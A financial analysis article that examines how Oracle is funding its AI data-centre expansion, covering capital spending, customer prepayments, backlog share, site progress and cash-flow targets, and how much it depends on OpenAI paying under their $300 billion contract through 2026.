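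According to capefearadvisors, Oracle's management forecast on the June results call that net capital expenditure would take about $70 billion in cash in fiscal 2027, on top of $20 billion to $25 billion that customers would pay in advance. Together, these sums would at least equal Oracle's forecast revenue of $90 billion for the year. Oracle expected to raise about $40 billion more from debt and shares, including the unused $20 billion share programme, and repeated that it would issue no more debt in calendar 2026.

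Oracle can fund these plans, but with little to spare. The $70 billion outlay, debt repayments of $7 billion and dividends of $6 billion come to $83 billion. If operations bring in $27 billion, as they did in fiscal 2026 excluding customers' early payments, and investors provide $40 billion, Oracle would have to spend about $16 billion of its cash, or half of it, just as OpenAI's payments were due to begin. Faster growth would help, and Oracle says it can delay some of its spending.

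Oracle's shares fell after the results, probably because of its spending plans, judging by the headline of interactive investor's *Oracle spending plans make investors nervous*. Revenue had grown by 21% in the quarter and the backlog by $85 billion, but since December investors had been paying more attention to what the growth would cost.

### Chips that the customer pays for

Oracle's main new way of reducing that cost was to have customers pay for the chips. Customers either paid Oracle in advance to buy the chips or bought the chips themselves and supplied them for Oracle to install and run. In March, Oracle said that most of the quarter's growth in its backlog came from large AI contracts with these arrangements, and that it did not expect to raise any extra money for them. By June, the prepaid and customer-supplied parts of its large AI contracts totalled $75 billion.

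The arrangement also moves risk away from Oracle. If a customer that brought its own chips goes bankrupt, Oracle has to fill the building again but has no debt for the chips. In return, it presumably earns less revenue per gigawatt. Management said on the June call that margins on the new contracts were at least as good as on the old ones, but Oracle doesn't publish the figures needed to check this.

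Little of the $75 billion had arrived by the end of May. In fiscal 2026 Oracle received $4.6 billion of prepayments so far ahead of delivery that accounting rules treat them partly as loans from the customer. It had received no such prepayments in the previous two years. Oracle counts this money as cash from operations, so without it free cash flow would have been negative $28.3 billion. Most of the rest was still to come, or will arrive as hardware and never appear as cash.

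The new terms help with the OpenAI contract mostly indirectly, because the newer contracts use less of Oracle's capacity to borrow. Oracle linked the terms to contracts added to its backlog from December 2025 onwards, and OpenAI had signed in July 2025. Neither company has announced a change to the older contract, and in February Oracle was still raising money to build capacity for customers including OpenAI. OpenAI is also poorly placed to pay tens of billions of dollars in advance, since it spends more than it earns.

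### OpenAI's share of the backlog

At the end of May, Oracle's backlog stood at $638 billion. If all $300 billion of the OpenAI contract has been in the backlog since August 2025, its share has fallen steadily:

- 66% of $455 billion at the end of August 2025
- 57% of $523 billion at the end of November
- 54% of $553 billion at the end of February 2026
- 47% of $638 billion at the end of May

The assumption is reasonable, since Oracle would keep the whole contract in its backlog until it began delivering capacity, unless the companies changed the terms. The calculation could still understate Oracle's dependence on OpenAI. According to interactive investor, people believe that OpenAI also accounts for some of the recent growth, and any new contracts would be in addition to the $300 billion.

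OpenAI's share of Oracle's backlog has fallen because Oracle has found other customers. Excluding OpenAI's $300 billion, the backlog grew from $155 billion to $338 billion in nine months. But Oracle would still lose as much if OpenAI failed, and the newer contracts differ in who pays for the chips. If the backlog includes all of the $75 billion and none of that is OpenAI's, OpenAI accounts for 53% of the rest of the backlog.

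Oracle does not name the customers behind its backlog. It does disclose that no customer provided 10% or more of its revenue in fiscal 2026, so OpenAI accounted for less than $6.7 billion that year. The new contract, which begins in fiscal 2028, averages about nine times that amount a year. Unless Oracle's other revenue grows enormously, OpenAI will pass the 10% mark in the contract's first year.

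The annual report also gives a new timetable for turning the backlog into revenue. Oracle expects to recognize 12% within twelve months, 34% over the next two years, another 34% over the two years after that, and the rest later. Oracle's fiscal year ends in May, so these periods line up with the possible payment schedules for OpenAI's contract.

| Fiscal years | Backlog due to become revenue | OpenAI's part, if payments are even | OpenAI's part, if they rise from $30bn |
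|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $77bn | none | none |
| 2028–2029 | $217bn | $120bn (55%) | $75bn (35%) |
| 2030–2031 | $217bn | $120bn (55%) | $135bn (62%) |
| 2032 onwards | $128bn | $60bn (47%) | $90bn (71%) |

The $77 billion due in fiscal 2027 would cover most of Oracle's $90 billion revenue forecast, so the company can probably have a good year whatever happens to OpenAI. Oracle depends more on OpenAI later, since on either schedule OpenAI accounts for more than half of the backlog due in fiscal 2030 and 2031. The rising schedule slightly exceeded the last part of the August 2025 backlog. It now fits, but this isn't evidence that the schedule is right, because newer contracts have also enlarged the later periods.

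Oracle's commitments to its landlords last much longer. At the end of May it had signed $260 billion of leases that had not yet begun, up from $99.8 billion in August. Nearly all were for data centres, with terms of fifteen to nineteen years. Leases do not count as liabilities on Oracle's balance sheet until they start. Oracle had also guaranteed up to $3.3 billion of one landlord's borrowing. In its annual report, Oracle warns that if important customers cannot pay, it "could be locked into multi-year commitments for excess data center space", and that some customers may be heavily in debt. This warning fits the OpenAI contract rather well, although companies also list unlikely risks in their annual reports.

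### OpenAI's finances

OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13 billion, the Financial Times reported, a gap of $21 billion before any payments due under this contract. The Decoder's *OpenAI misses revenue targets as Anthropic and Google close in* puts the year's loss at about $8 billion. The two figures probably measure different things, since expenses can include items that use no cash, such as share awards. For 2026, The Decoder reported, OpenAI was aiming for revenue of $30 billion and expected to use up $25 billion of cash.

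In April there were signs that OpenAI might miss the revenue target. The Wall Street Journal reported on 27 April, according to a Reuters summary, that OpenAI had missed several monthly revenue targets after losing business customers and programmers to its rival Anthropic. The report, based on unnamed sources, also said Friar had told other executives that OpenAI might not be able to pay for future computing contracts if revenue did not grow fast enough. Altman and Friar called this "ridiculous" and said they were "totally aligned on buying as much compute as we can".

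In the reply Reuters quotes, they deny disagreeing with each other but give no revenue figures. The arithmetic behind Friar's reported warning is hard to dispute, because OpenAI's plan for paying Oracle assumes that revenue will double in 2027. But a few weak months are little evidence of what revenue will be in 2028, when the large bills arrive. Investors took the report seriously. Fortune (2026) reports that CoreWeave's shares fell 7% and those of SoftBank, OpenAI's largest investor, nearly 10%. It also quotes the technology investor Gene Munster, who believed the report but thought people were "over-analyzing" it, because OpenAI was still growing.

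By then OpenAI was planning to spend up to $600 billion on compute through 2030, according to Fortune (2026). Under the two payment schedules above, Oracle would receive between $179 billion and $215 billion by the end of 2030, or roughly a third of the total. The $600 billion isn't directly comparable to the $1.4 trillion that Altman had mentioned in November, because that sum covered eight years.

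Renting these data centres instead of borrowing to build them keeps the debt off OpenAI's balance sheet and makes its accounts look healthier. For the Texas and Wisconsin sites, banks lend to the developer, the developer leases the buildings to Oracle, and Oracle borrows to fill them with chips. OpenAI has still promised to pay enough to cover everyone's costs and Oracle's profit.

Investors were still willing to back OpenAI, valuing it at $852 billion in a 2026 funding round. Oracle may have been referring to this fundraising when it said in March that some of the largest buyers of AI computing had "recently strengthened their financial positions quite substantially". In July the press reported talks about a guarantee from Nvidia, but for a data-centre campus outside Oracle's contract with OpenAI. A similar guarantee for that contract would be very valuable to Oracle.

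In June OpenAI filed confidentially to go public, which lets US regulators review its draft documents before investors see them. Companies going public normally have to disclose their large purchase commitments, so the public version of the filing could show for the first time how much OpenAI owes Oracle and when the payments are due.

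## Where funding and delivery stand, September to December 2026

By September 2026 Oracle was delivering computing capacity much faster than a year earlier. In its 10 September results, Oracle (2026) reported that it had delivered 850 megawatts and more than 300,000 chips to AI customers since the end of May, almost three times the capacity it delivered in the previous quarter. Cloud infrastructure revenue rose 121% from a year earlier to $7.4 billion. The backlog reached $664 billion. OpenAI's contract would make up 45% of that if the backlog includes all $300 billion.

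These figures weaken one of the critics' objections. At 850 megawatts a quarter, Oracle would need about sixteen months to build OpenAI's 4.5 gigawatts, compared with nearly three years at the pace of late 2025. This estimate assumes that OpenAI gets everything Oracle builds, but so far the new capacity has come from sites other than the ones this contract seems to depend on.

### The sites

Oracle mentions Abilene most often, but the companies have described the contract's 4.5 gigawatts as additional to that campus. In the quarter to August, Oracle delivered nothing from the four other large sites discussed on its September results call. The table draws on Oracle's *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) and a statement it published on 20 November.

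| Site | State in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Six of eight buildings delivered by September; "nearly complete" in November |
| Shackelford, Texas | All permits granted; first racks of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips due within weeks |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | Construction on schedule, according to Oracle; air permit still pending |
| Wisconsin | Construction on schedule, according to Oracle; power supply still being worked out |
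| Michigan | Nothing delivered by the end of August |

Clay Magouyrk, one of Oracle's two chief executives, put the New Mexico and Wisconsin sites at around a gigawatt each, and Oracle describes Shackelford as gigawatt-scale. If Michigan is similar, the four sites would total close to the contract's 4.5 gigawatts. Oracle had therefore probably delivered little or none of the contract's capacity by the end of August 2026. The contract starts in 2027, so this isn't late, but it means the record quarter is only indirect evidence about the contract.

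Abilene shows that Oracle can build for OpenAI at this scale. Oracle delivered 131,000 chips there in the quarter, nearly twice as many as in the previous quarter, and OpenAI trained its GPT-6 Astra model on the campus. The six finished buildings provide 618 megawatts, which Oracle counts as 75% of the total. That implies about 820 megawatts for the whole campus, well short of the 1.2 gigawatts reported in 2025. Most likely, Oracle counts only the power that reaches the computers, while the 1.2-gigawatt figure includes cooling and other equipment.

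Electricity is the main difficulty at the two sites that worried analysts. In New Mexico, Oracle plans to generate power on site with fuel cells and needs the air permit to do so. In Wisconsin, it will rely on the grid and has to agree the supply with the utilities and the state regulator. Asked about rumoured delays, Magouyrk said that neither site affected the revenue forecast for fiscal 2027 and that Oracle had backup options. He called a plan that needs every site to finish on time "a bad plan". But a delay at either site would do more harm in fiscal 2028, when OpenAI's large payments begin, and his answer does not cover that year.

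The first Vera Rubin racks may already be slightly late. In September Magouyrk expected to deliver them in the quarter that ended on 30 November, but on 20 November Oracle was still promising that the handover at Shackelford would happen in "the coming weeks". A delay of a few weeks would hardly matter. Oracle's next results, due on 14 December 2026, should show whether the racks arrived.

### How prepayments changed the cash flow

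Oracle's operations generated a record $23.1 billion of cash in the quarter to August, nearly three times as much as a year earlier. Almost half came from customer prepayments. The table separates these prepayments from the rest of the cash, using the accounts Oracle (2026) published with its results.

| | Quarter to August 2025 | Quarter to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations, without these prepayments | $8.1bn | $11.7bn |
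| Customer prepayments | none | $11.4bn |
| Capital expenditure | $8.5bn | $28.5bn |
| Free cash flow | –$0.4bn | –$5.4bn |
| Free cash flow, without these prepayments | –$0.4bn | –$16.8bn |

The prepayments give Oracle cash it would otherwise have to borrow. But Oracle must provide the capacity later, and the customer will then have less left to pay. The prepayments will also help less during the rest of fiscal 2027, because about half of the amount Oracle expected for the year arrived in the first three months.

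Hilary Maxson, who became Oracle's chief financial officer in April, expected capital expenditure to stay high, at $90 billion to $95 billion for the full year, with no more than $70 billion coming from Oracle's own cash. Oracle used $18 billion of that $70 billion in the first quarter.

Oracle also signed more than $30 billion of new AI contracts in the quarter and said it would not need to raise more money for them. The contracts still require capital expenditure, Magouyrk told an analyst who had assumed otherwise, because somebody has to buy the chips. If the customer does not provide the money, a supplier can let Oracle pay gradually as the customer pays Oracle. This vendor financing became important to Oracle's plans in the autumn. It is riskier for Oracle than using customers' money if the supplier still expects to be paid after the customer stops paying. Oracle has not published the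 terms.

### Why the shares had fallen

Despite this growth, Oracle's shares had fallen 33% in 2026 by late October (Dina, 2026, *Oracle shares jump as it targets $30B in free cash flow*). They were then roughly 60% below their 10 September 2025 close of $328.33.

Oracle's shares fell because investors would pay much less for each dollar of earnings, even as profits rose. The company forecast adjusted earnings of $8.10 a share for fiscal 2027, up from $7.63 the year before. The share price fell from a peak of about 43 times the earnings of the fiscal year then under way to 16 times at about $130.

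Oracle met its infrastructure revenue target for fiscal 2026, but its capital expenditure was 59% above its original forecast, though some of that spending was for later years. The spending diluted shareholders' stakes and increased the risk to lenders. In July the rating agency S&P cut Oracle's credit rating to one notch above junk, and many bond funds can't buy junk-rated debt. Between June and August Oracle sold $20 billion of new shares, and the average number of shares in the quarter was 5% higher than a year earlier. Interest costs rose 55%.

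Oracle's accounts imply that its gross margin also fell, from 67% to 60% in a year. Maxson attributed this to the cost of opening data centres and to the growing share of the business that comes from infrastructure, which earns less on each dollar of revenue than software does. She expected the decline to level off over the next couple of years, as Oracle finishes its expansion. Excluding items such as share awards, the operating margin held steady at 42% because Oracle had cut other costs.

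Cash was probably the biggest of these worries. Analysts had expected Oracle's free cash flow to still be negative in fiscal 2029, and in September Maxson declined to say when it would turn positive. On 28 October she gave a date, and the shares rose by as much as 14% that day, although Oracle left its long-term revenue target unchanged.

### Raising the last $20 billion

Before the investor day on 28 October, Oracle appeared to be looking for another way to pay for chips. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was in talks with the investment firm Apollo and the bank Goldman Sachs about leasing them, according to Insider Monkey's *Oracle’s (ORCL) Growing but Can It Pay for the Buildout?* In such a deal, outside investors buy the chips and Oracle rents them, paying over several years instead of upfront. Oracle would still owe the rent if its own customer failed to pay.

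At the investor day, Maxson forecast that free cash flow would turn positive late in fiscal 2028 and reach $30 billion in fiscal 2029. Oracle (2026) also targeted revenue of at least $225 billion in fiscal 2030, more than three times the fiscal 2026 figure, with an operating margin of at least 40%.

The most reassuring promise for shareholders was Oracle's $20 billion limit on new fundraising until May 2030. Scott (2026) explains that half could be shares and half new debt, and that the limit excludes debt that replaces older debt. By that description it also seems to exclude leases and vendor financing, so Oracle could keep to the limit and still take on large new obligations.

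Maxson planned to add seven gigawatts of capacity by the end of fiscal 2028, or about one gigawatt a quarter, which is more than Oracle has added in any quarter so far. At NewStreet Research's estimate of $35 billion of chips per gigawatt, that would require about $245 billion of chips. If Oracle spends as much in fiscal 2028 as it plans to in fiscal 2027, its capital expenditure over the two years will be around $185 billion. On these rough numbers, at least $60 billion of hardware would have to come from customers or leasing.

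Oracle raised the whole $20 billion within weeks. *Oracle Says Its OpenAI Infrastructure Deal Is Fully Funded* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company sold about $10 billion of shares and $10 billion of debt in November. Together with the summer's share sale, that makes $40 billion, the amount Oracle had announced in June for fiscal 2027. In October, Oracle did not increase that amount, but it promised to raise no more for three and a half years.

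The new limit is better read as an intention than as a guarantee, because Oracle had earlier said it would issue no more bonds in calendar 2026 and then sold more in November. That $10 billion sale was small compared with the $125 billion Oracle already owed.

### The statement of 20 November

On Friday 20 November, one minute after the New York markets closed, Oracle announced on X that it had secured "all the funding we need to fulfill our contract with OpenAI". It called itself the first hyperscaler (an operator of very large cloud data centres) to be "fully funded for this investment cycle". It said further private talks with suppliers were "just additional options" and any media reports to the contrary would be "incorrect and wrong".

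Dina (2026) points out in *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise* that Oracle did not say which reports it meant. The statement refers to reports that "will come out", so Oracle was probably answering a story it expected but nobody had yet published. The story was presumably about Oracle's talks with suppliers, since Oracle took care to play those down. The October report on Apollo and Goldman Sachs fits less well, because it was already public and neither firm makes chips.

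The shares rose by up to 3.3% in after-hours trading, a much smaller reaction than in October. According to Faisal, the S&P 500 was sliding into a correction at the time, usually defined as a fall of 10% or more from a recent peak.

Oracle's claim is believable for fiscal 2027. It had $37 billion of cash and securities at the end of August, and the November sales added about $20 billion. Excluding the prepayments, cash from operations was 44% higher in the first quarter than a year earlier. If it keeps growing at that rate, the other three quarters will bring in about $28 billion. Oracle would spend up to $52 billion of its own cash on construction and chips in those quarters, and about $12 billion on dividends and debt that falls due. That would leave it with roughly $20 billion at the end of May 2027.

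Oracle's funding for fiscal 2028 is harder to check. Oracle has described that year as another one of peak spending, and it has now reached its self-imposed limit on raising money from share sales and new debt. The rest must come from suppliers, prepayments and customers' regular payments. OpenAI's payments under the contract begin that year, so Oracle's funding for the contract seems to include money that OpenAI has yet to pay.

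Costs could also rise. Magouyrk said in September that components were becoming more expensive, but that Oracle was charging customers more and still expected the margins it had forecast for AI infrastructure. Oracle can charge more on new contracts, but OpenAI agreed its terms in July 2025. If the price is fixed, Oracle has to absorb any increase it did not plan for.

### What still depends on OpenAI

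Oracle's statement covers only its own ability to pay for the data centres. Its new targets assume that somebody will pay to use them, but the statement doesn't address whether OpenAI can. The table compares the targets with OpenAI's possible payments.

| Fiscal year | Oracle's target | OpenAI's payments, if even | OpenAI's payments, if rising from $30bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | Positive free cash flow in the second half | $60bn | $30bn |
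| 2029 | More than $30bn of free cash flow | $60bn | $45bn |
| 2030 | At least $225bn of revenue | $60bn | $60bn |

In fiscal 2029, OpenAI's payments would exceed Oracle's free cash flow target on either schedule. By then Oracle will have bought most of the chips and will owe rent on the buildings, so switching off the chips would save it little. If OpenAI failed to pay and no other customer replaced it, Oracle would almost certainly miss the cash flow target. In fiscal 2030, OpenAI would provide about 27% of Oracle's revenue target.

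OpenAI reportedly expected to spend more cash than it took in during 2026, so it has no surplus to save towards its first bills in 2027. It needs revenue to keep growing very fast, or more money from investors, and probably both. The stock-market listing it filed for in June is one obvious source of investor money.

Oracle has better evidence than it did a year ago that it could find other customers. Its AI chips were in use 97.9% of the time in the quarter to August. When contracts for older chips ended, Oracle renewed or resold the capacity at prices 20% higher, though most of those chips were at least four years old. Critics had often argued that chips lose their value much sooner. But Oracle was reselling during a shortage, and presumably in small amounts. If OpenAI could not pay, Oracle would have to find customers for up to 4.5 gigawatts, more than five times what it delivered in its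 best quarter, and the shortage might well have ended by then.
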